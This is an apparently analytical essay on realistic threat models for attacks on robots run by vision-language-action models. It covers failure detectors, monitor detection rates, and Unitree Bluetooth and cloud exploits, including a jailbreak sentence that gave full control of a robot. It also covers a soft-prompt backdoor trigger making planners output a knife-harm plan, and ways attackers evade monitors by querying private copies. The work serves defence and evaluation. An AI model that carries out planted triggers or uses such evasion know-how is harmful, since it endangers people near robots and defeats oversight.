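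Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a detector called FAIL-Detect only on successful attempts, so that it flags anything unlike them. They tested it on models trained for particular tasks, not on general-purpose VLA models. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag) was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use the best of several versions in each test, so a defender who had to choose one in advance would do worse. On average, the fastest version raised the alarm before a successful attempt would have finished.

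Both detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of successful runs to limit false alarms to a chosen rate. This limit holds only if later runs resemble the sample, and it doesn't cover missed failures. When Xu and colleagues gave a real robot a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour, some versions of their detector flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions worked better. An owner who sees many alarms after rearranging a room therefore can't conclude that someone is attacking the robot.

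Failure detectors published in 2026 are more accurate or need less computing. The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier detector of the same general type. Its alarms came close to the moment that people had marked as the start of the failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure and adds little delay.

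### What a false alarm costs

An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot can act on it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved simulated rollouts at regular intervals and restarted them from those points 128,340 times, to compare letting the robot carry on against running a short scripted recovery. In one group of 66 failures, only 34 included a point from which either option had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. In the other 32, an alarm would have helped only if the robot started again from the beginning.

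Starting again wastes time if the alarm was false. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting is worthwhile is

f = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T − t) / (Δ + C)

where p is the share of rollouts that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and c is the cost of each time step, counting one reset as 1. T is when a failed rollout would have ended, and t is when the alarm came. The top of the fraction is the time saved by ending failures early. The bottom is the cost of a false alarm, made up of the needless reset, adjusted for any time saved by stopping early (Δ), and the expected cost of completing the task again (C).

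For a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit on interrupting successful rollouts was between 2.0% and 3.3%. Existing detectors are far from meeting this limit. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% would interrupt 24% of successful rollouts if it did equally well on failures and successes. A detector that checks every frame, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, would interrupt about one in six rollouts of 180 frames. In the main comparisons by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, none of the real monitors did better than never intervening.

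The limit is based only on lost time, since every failure in the study ended with the robot running out of time. An owner would accept more false alarms if a failure could injure someone. The robot could also record an alarm for later review instead of stopping, so that a false alarm would take only a little of the reviewer's time.

### Detecting probing and detecting a finished attack

The tests of SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Hide-and-Seek used ordinary failures and disturbances, such as a bumped camera or a person pulling a towel away. None included an attacker who tried one input after another on the robot.

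Some other studies do test monitors against deliberate attacks, but only against finished attacks, not the queries used to develop them. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines a monitor that checks whether a robot's movements match its written plan. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught every attack that swapped the name of one object for another. Even at a 10% false-alarm rate, it caught only 6.7% of attacks whose text was designed to avoid detection, and 19% to 38% of attacks that made small changes to the image.

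Other defences look for the patch itself. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) identifies an internal feature of a VLA model that responds to patches, and suppresses it only when a detector finds signs of an attack. This improved task success when a patch came and went, whereas constant suppression made the robot much worse at its tasks. *RECLAIM* (2026) cleans suspicious parts of the image instead of rejecting the whole frame. With this defence, OpenVLA completed 38% to 55% of its simulated tasks under four patch attacks, compared with about 76% in Han and colleagues' tests without a patch or a defence.

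Probing gives a defender more chances to detect an attacker than a finished attack does. By the earlier formula for staying unnoticed, a monitor with a 10% chance of noticing each trial would have a 99.5% chance of noticing at least one of 50. It would miss a single final attempt 90% of the time. A monitor too weak to stop a finished attack might still reveal the probing that came before it, if someone reviewed its alarms together instead of one by one.

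A monitor that reads the model's internal features might also detect trials that a bystander would miss. A patch that fails to stop the arm may still disturb the features slightly, and several such disturbances in front of the same shelf would be suspicious. To test this, researchers would need to record a search on a physical robot and compare it with weeks of normal operation.

### Failure records, fleet logs and witnesses

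The simplest record a defender can keep is a count of failures, which is most useful when the robot is reliable. Suppose a robot does 100 tasks a day, and an attacker interferes with 20 of them so that half of those fail. If the robot normally fails 5% of its tasks, the expected number of failures rises from 5 to 14, about four standard deviations above normal. If it normally fails 23.5%, as OpenVLA did in simulation, the expected number rises from 23.5 to about 29. That is only 1.2 standard deviations above normal, so the defender would probably mistake the extra failures for ordinary variation.

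Counting failures also misses most of the trials in a search that stops at its first success, as RIBA's does. Unusual pauses in a robot's movement may be more informative than the total number of failures. One monitor that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested measures the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. It did more harm than good when each alarm triggered a reset, but defenders could use a log of such pauses to spot an arm that kept freezing at the same place.

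An attacker who tries a patch once at each of ten sites would cause at most one odd failure per site, which no single owner would find suspicious. A company with many robots could connect these failures by comparing the robots' logs centrally, especially if it kept the camera images from just before each failure, so that someone could look for the same sign or pattern. Keeping those images would create a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues raised this concern about storing users' queries, and images from inside people's homes are more sensitive.

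Witnesses can notice things that no failure log contains, such as a stranger taping a picture to a table or holding a tablet in front of the camera. They are also more likely than software to connect the stranger with the malfunction. But many robots work without anyone watching closely, and a witness has to know whom to tell.

### Queries that never reach the victim's robot

Every monitor discussed so far works only if the attacker uses the victim's robot or server. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that looks for sequences of queries can't detect an attack prepared without querying the target. If the attacker searched for an attack on a private copy of the target, the victim's logs would therefore contain no record of the search.

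A language model provider or a robot's maker may see part of an attacker's preparation. If the attacker tests instructions on a hosted model, the provider can compare queries across accounts, though it would have to recognise that text about robots was meant for an attack on one. If the attacker practises on a purchased robot that sends reports to its maker, those reports may show a long series of strange failures from one customer. But a customer testing the robot's limits for legitimate reasons could produce a similar record, and an attacker may be able to stop the reports by disconnecting the robot from the network.

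An attacker who also has a copy of the monitor could discard any patch that sets it off before going near the victim. The victim's own monitor could then detect the attack only during the final attempt, or during a few attempts with finished patches.

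## What realistic threat models for robots should assume

How much an attacker can learn before the final attempt depends mostly on who the attacker is. Someone who owns a robot of the same type can test attacks many times in private, but a stranger in a corridor has to test them in front of witnesses. A useful threat model therefore specifies a particular attacker and that person's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Its writers should also consider whether the attacker would target the AI model at all, because ordinary software flaws have repeatedly given researchers full control of robots.

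### Five attackers

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Attacker | Access | Cheap queries | Visible queries | Fixed costs | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Whatever the robot sees and hears, and perhaps its Bluetooth | Tests on a public model that may resemble the robot's | Every sign, sound or object tried near the robot | A printed sign or a phone | Stopping or embarrassing the robot |
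| Legitimate user | Instructions, the app and the workspace | Odd instructions mixed in with ordinary work | Refused commands in a log, and failed tasks | Almost none | Getting round a restriction, or sabotage that looks like an accident |
| Owner of the same robot | The hardware, its software and often the model | Any number, at the cost of time and wear | Only the attempts on other people's robots | The robot, plus weeks or months of work | An attack that works on many robots |
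| Remote intruder | The network, a cloud account or the robot's own computer | Model outputs at computer speed, if the intruder can reach the model | Unusual network traffic, and any movement | Finding a flaw, or very little once someone has published one | Spying, extortion or control |
| Someone who tampers before delivery | Training data, weights or firmware | All the testing they do before the robot ships | The moment when the hidden behaviour appears | A place in the supply chain, and some computing | Hidden control of robots that buyers trust |

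One person can fit several rows. An attacker might buy a robot, find a flaw in it at home, and then use the flaw as a passer-by. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the first two steps. Laflamme and another researcher pooled their money for a Unitree Go2 robot dog and spent seven days working on it. They reported several findings, including two ways to run their own programs on the robot.

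An attacker can also learn a lot about other people's robots by buying one. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who bought two Shark robot vacuums and found that a digital certificate from one let him control the other. On models with the hardware for it, he could also watch the camera and read the stored map of the home. In 24 hours, he saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one cloud region, although this doesn't prove that he could have controlled all those robots. The manufacturer fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026.

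A passer-by may be able to attack a robot without coming close to it. IOActive (2026), a security firm, found that an exoskeleton accepted 177 Bluetooth commands without a login from up to 70 metres away, including some that control its motors. Bystanders would be unlikely to connect someone at that distance with the malfunction, which undermines the assumption that physical access makes an attacker conspicuous.

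### Taking control without querying the model

Three studies of robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company, show how ordinary flaws compare with attacks on a model.

Researchers published the first, UniPwn, in September 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the robots' Wi-Fi setup that let someone nearby take full control of a robot's computer over Bluetooth. The entry covers the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, because all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics and had no part in UniPwn, accused Unitree of ignoring earlier warnings.

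In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented a broader study, *Skynet Starter Kit*, at 39C3, a hacker congress in Germany. They broke into Unitree robots through Bluetooth, a longer-range radio link and the company's cloud service. In one attack, a single spoken or typed sentence got past the restrictions on the robot's language model, and from there the researchers gained full control of the robot's computer. By combining this with a flaw in the cloud service, they could take over any G1 connected to the internet. Their abstract doesn't state how many sentences they tried before one worked, but they had their own robots to test them on.

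That route makes it hard to separate an attack on a model from an attack on software. The sentence is a jailbreak meant to reach the underlying computer, after which the model's behaviour no longer mattered.

Olivier Laflamme published the third study, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1, a $20,000 humanoid. He found two separate ways to gain full control. One works over a network connection to the robot. The other starts over Bluetooth, without pairing, and originally depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account. A compromised G1 could attack the next one in range, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

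Unitree fixed the cloud service in July, about two months after the report. The Bluetooth route now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed the remaining flaws. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 four days later. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this version should block the Bluetooth route, but that Laflamme had not checked it himself.

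A software flaw like this costs more to find than an adversarial patch, but it works more reliably once found. If three months of skilled work costs $30,000 (an invented figure) and the robot costs $20,000, the attacker spends $50,000, or $500 per robot if the attack reaches 100 of them. The attacker doesn't have to estimate a success rate from dozens of rollouts, because the same software should respond the same way on each machine.

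The advantage of exploiting a software flaw can also disappear suddenly. One change to Unitree's servers broke the demonstrated Bluetooth route for every G1 at once. To correct a model's response to a printed patch, the developer would have to retrain the model or add a defence, and the defences tested so far stop only some attacks. Even a robot with perfect software has to look at whatever people put in front of it. Attacks on the model are therefore less reliable than attacks on software flaws, but may last longer.

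An intruder can also use a software flaw to prepare an attack on the model. Paganini quotes Laflamme's warning that someone with control of a G1 could replace its onboard AI models, plant hidden behaviour in them or switch off collision detection. The intruder could presumably also copy a private model and query the copy without the owner seeing, even after the owner fixed the flaw.

### What the vulnerability database counts

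The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known robot security flaws on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit the flaws in 897 of the 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 probably require the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software or get help from a user.

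The 79.1% includes drones and AI software. For robots alone, the database has 255 records:

| Robot-specific records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable over a network, with no login and no action by a user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

These figures are shares of known flaws, so they don't show what share of robots is vulnerable or how often criminals attack them. Researchers may also look harder for remote flaws, which attract more attention and larger rewards. The safety figure is the group's own judgement, and the group has some stake in the subject. According to its statement on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, researchers from the security company VicOne organise its Robotic Hacking Village.

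The fix rate may be the most useful figure for a threat model. In the database, 90% of flaws in AI software had confirmed fixes, compared with about half of those in robots. A missing record of a fix doesn't prove that the flaw is still there, but anyone who assumes that all of a robot's known flaws have been fixed will often be wrong. For example, Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no solution for three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without a login.

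The database can't show how dangerous software flaws are compared with adversarial patches, because researchers who find a patch that fools a VLA model usually publish a paper rather than file a vulnerability record.

### A trigger planted before delivery

Someone who tampers with a model before delivery can avoid almost all the cost of querying a physical robot. In *MuTRAP*, a Binghamton University study accepted at a 2026 robotics conference, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked language models that plan a robot's tasks. The compromised planner behaves normally until an instruction contains a trigger, such as a nonsense word, and then produces a harmful plan.

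The attack suits a common arrangement in which many robots use one language model on a central server. Each robot adapts that model with a soft prompt, a short list of trained numbers placed before the instruction. The attacker can't change the central model, but either supplies the data for training the soft prompt or does the training. They choose the soft prompt P that minimises

E[L(F(P ⊕ x), y)] + E[L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), yₜ)]

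where F is the central model, x is a task, y is the correct plan, τ is the trigger and yₜ is the attacker's plan. The symbol ⊕ means joining the pieces together, L measures how far the model's plan is from the intended one, and E is an average over the training examples. The first term keeps the planner useful, and the second plants the trigger.

Al Nahian and colleagues tried this on seven open models, with two triggers each. The attack scored between 97.3% and 100%, and the planners almost never produced harmful steps without a trigger. The score gives partial credit for each harmful step. The target plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), so every incomplete plan lost at least a third of a point. A score of 97.3% therefore means that at least 92% of the plans were complete.

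Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss the tampering. The researchers simulated plans from five of the models for six household tasks, and the average success rate was slightly higher after the attack than before. Success rates fell on some tasks but rose by similar amounts on others.

A buyer might do better by adding random words to test instructions. When the researchers planted ten triggers in one small model, words that were not triggers still set off the harmful plan in 2.5% of tests. With triggers chosen by hand, they did so in 71.6%. At the 2.5% rate, a buyer who tested 100 instructions this way would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan, if the tests were independent. The defender makes these queries, and they need only text. The study didn't try this defence, and non-trigger words may set off the harmful plan less often in the most common version of the attack,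 which has two triggers.

The only hardware evidence is a demonstration in which a real arm on a wheeled base followed a triggered plan with a toy knife and a toy hand. The paper doesn't report the number of trials. It covers only household tasks and open models, and because it studies planners, its success rates may not apply to VLA models. The attack's fixed cost looks low, since a single graphics card can run all the language-model experiments. The attacker's harder task is to get someone to adopt the soft prompt and later to get the trigger into an instruction.

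Attackers can tamper with a robot through its firmware as well as its training. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting the encryption of Unitree's firmware updates, then alter the updates in ways the robots would accept. The flaw appeared to affect all of the company's products in February 2026. A dishonest reseller could use a weakness like this to change a robot's software without knowing anything about machine learning.

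### A warehouse robot with a customised open model

In a hypothetical warehouse, 30 robot arms move items from shelves into boxes. The operator has fine-tuned the public VLA model π₀ on its own recordings. Each arm makes 1,000 picks a day, and 2% of them fail even with a harmless label in view. These numbers are invented, but the attack rates below come from the earlier simulated tests by Xu and colleagues.

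A delivery driver could stick a patch to a shelf, where it might stay in view for 20 picks before someone removed it. The driver has never queried the operator's model and can prepare the patch using only the public version. In the simulated tests, a patch prepared this way made a fine-tuned π₀ fail about 6% of the tasks it would have completed with a random patch in view. A patch made with the fine-tuned model's own vision encoder made it fail about 33%.

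| Patch on the shelf | Expected failures in 20 picks |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.4 |
| Prepared on the public model | 1.5 |
| Prepared on a stolen copy of the operator's model | 6.9 |

With the public model, the driver gets about one extra failure per visit and can't tell whether the patch caused it. With a stolen copy of the fine-tuned model, the same visit causes an obvious disruption. Both effects would probably be smaller on a real arm, since the simulated attack put a patch in each of the robot's two camera views. The relative difference between them is still a good reason to protect the fine-tuned model as carefully as a password.

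Warehouse workers can give the arms instructions all day. The search for misspelled instructions described earlier used up to 128 candidate rollouts per target, about an eighth of one arm's daily picks. But it also needed direct access to the model, and the worker's strange orders would appear in the log. The operator can block most of these attacks by accepting only orders from a fixed list, which a warehouse probably uses anyway. The list would also keep trigger words out of typed orders.

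Someone who buys the same arm gets the hardware and the public model, but not the operator's recordings. They could fine-tune their own version on similar boxes, though the expense makes sense only if the attack works at many sites. But if the supplier customised the model once and sold it to every warehouse, any customer could try to extract the weights from their own arm. A customer who succeeded would have white-box access to the model at every other warehouse. The operator should ask the supplier who else has the same weights.

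A remote intruder who reaches an arm's controller can move the arm directly and doesn't need a patch. An intruder who reaches only the server that stores the operator's models can steal the model, which makes the delivery driver's attack more than four times as damaging. A contractor who does the fine-tuning doesn't need to break in, and could plant a trigger and take their time testing it before handing over the model.

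For this warehouse, a sensible threat model would assume that attackers have the public model, the same type of arm and a few dozen physical trials. Evaluators should then repeat the tests with the fine-tuned weights to find out how much a leak would help attackers. A test that gave attackers 200,000 private queries to the operator's model, but assumed they hadn't stolen it, would not represent any of the five attackers well unless the model ran on a server that outsiders could reach. Before testing, the operator should update the arms' firmware and check who can reach them over the network, since an attacker who finds an open controller does not need to attack the model.

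### Whether defenders should assume white-box access

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give attacks that use a model's gradients, or large numbers of queries to estimate them. Eykholt and colleagues think the field assumes attackers have far more access than is realistic. Their main example is a published attack on a system that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access records, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe only 140 requests in a week. Anyone with that much access to the system could probably bypass the detector altogether, which would be a larger security problem for the hospital than adversarial examples.

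They suggest asking whether the access an attack assumes already implies a wider breach, and whether existing security measures would deal with that breach. The Unitree studies strengthen this argument for robots. If a stranger can take over a humanoid by Bluetooth, it seems pointless for an attacker to spend months on an adversarial patch that makes the robot drop things.

White-box access to a robot's model often requires no breach. An attacker can download π₀, for example. A developer who assumes that attackers lack the weights is also relying on a secret that many customers or contractors may share, and that the developer can't take back once it leaks. An attacker who has the weights can prepare an adversarial patch in private, without the visible activity that Eykholt and colleagues hope to detect.

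Athalye and colleagues wrote that it makes little sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for example to a few thousand iterations. This view is easier to reconcile with query limits on robots than on websites. An iteration on a downloaded copy of the model is only computation, so a defender has no good reason to assume a limit. But an iteration on the victim's robot arm takes time, wears out motors and may attract witnesses, so a limit there is realistic.

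*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses white-box attacks to measure the worst case and describes black-box attacks as the most realistic threat to deployed VLA models. But its black-box attacker may see the model's exact actions or scores, which a person watching the robot's arm can't. Some of its black-box attacks don't need this feedback, because they only add a misleading phrase to the instruction or noise to the image. A passer-by could say the phrase aloud to a robot that took spoken orders, but couldn't add noise to the camera's image file.

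Access to a public base model does not give an attacker the victim's fine-tuned weights. The difference between the two kinds of access was large for π₀ in the warehouse example, although much smaller for a model whose fine-tuning left it vulnerable. Threat models for any robot built on a public model should assume white-box access to the base model by default, and white-box access to the exact weights in the case of a leak. Developers should report results for both cases and say which attacker each represents. A developer who tests only the worst case may reject a cheap defence, such as site-specific fine-tuning, that would stop many real attackers.

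### What official taxonomies and standards cover

NIST, the US standards agency, revised its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy lists query access as one of several capabilities an attacker may have, alongside control of the training data, the model or its inputs. It defines query access as sending inputs to a model, typically one in the cloud, and receiving labels or confidence scores. This definition suits web services, but it doesn't distinguish between getting an output on a stored image and running a rollout on a real arm, so two robot attacks that require very different resources can receive the same description.

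MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closer. It distinguishes four kinds of access: to an interface that returns the model's predictions, to a product that contains the model, to the physical surroundings that supply its data, and full access to the model itself. A passer-by has physical access, and an owner may have all four. Eykholt and colleagues also use ATLAS to make the point that fooling a model is a middle stage of an attack and that reconnaissance comes earlier. But the categories don't specify how many attempts an attacker can make or who might see them.

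The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, from casual misuse to attacks by well-funded specialists. Neither standard sets a query budget for testing a learned model, but an evaluator could adapt the IEC 62443 grades to robots by counting physical trials, private copies and time near the machine as resources.

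### What a robot attack paper should report

Readers can't match an attack to an attacker unless the paper separates its costs. The black-box version of DURA, which Han and colleagues document better than most attacks, shows how much is usually missing:

| What to report | What readers can find for DURA |
|---|---|
| Outputs on stored images | 204,800 queries per patch, but not clearly how many images each one uses |
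| Control steps and rollouts used to design the attack | None, since the search used stored images |
| Trials on hardware | One task on a real arm, with no number of trials |
| Visible malfunctions during preparation | None on a robot, since no robot moved |
| Surrogate | None, since the attacker queries the victim's model |
| Clean failure rate | 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one in simulation, but none for the real arm |
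| Fixed costs | Timing tests for the search, but no estimate for a physical robot |

The count of hardware trials should include every pattern the researchers tried and abandoned. For example, the 40% success rate of the 2019 traffic-sign attack is misleading unless readers know that the researchers first screened about 1,500 candidates.

Visible malfunctions are harder to count, because researchers, unlike warehouse workers, know what to look for. Researchers could show viewers unlabeled recordings of attacked and ordinary rollouts and report how often the viewers notice something wrong. This would also measure the chance of discovery per trial, which defenders now have to guess.

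A paper should give the exact version of the surrogate model, how it is related to the victim's model, and whether the two share training data or a vision encoder. Fixed costs should include hardware, computing, and the researchers' time, as the accounts of UniBLEed do with a $20,000 robot and three months of work. The paper should also state what else an attacker could do with the access it assumes. If that attacker could already send movement commands to the arm, the researchers need to explain why anyone would use the patch.
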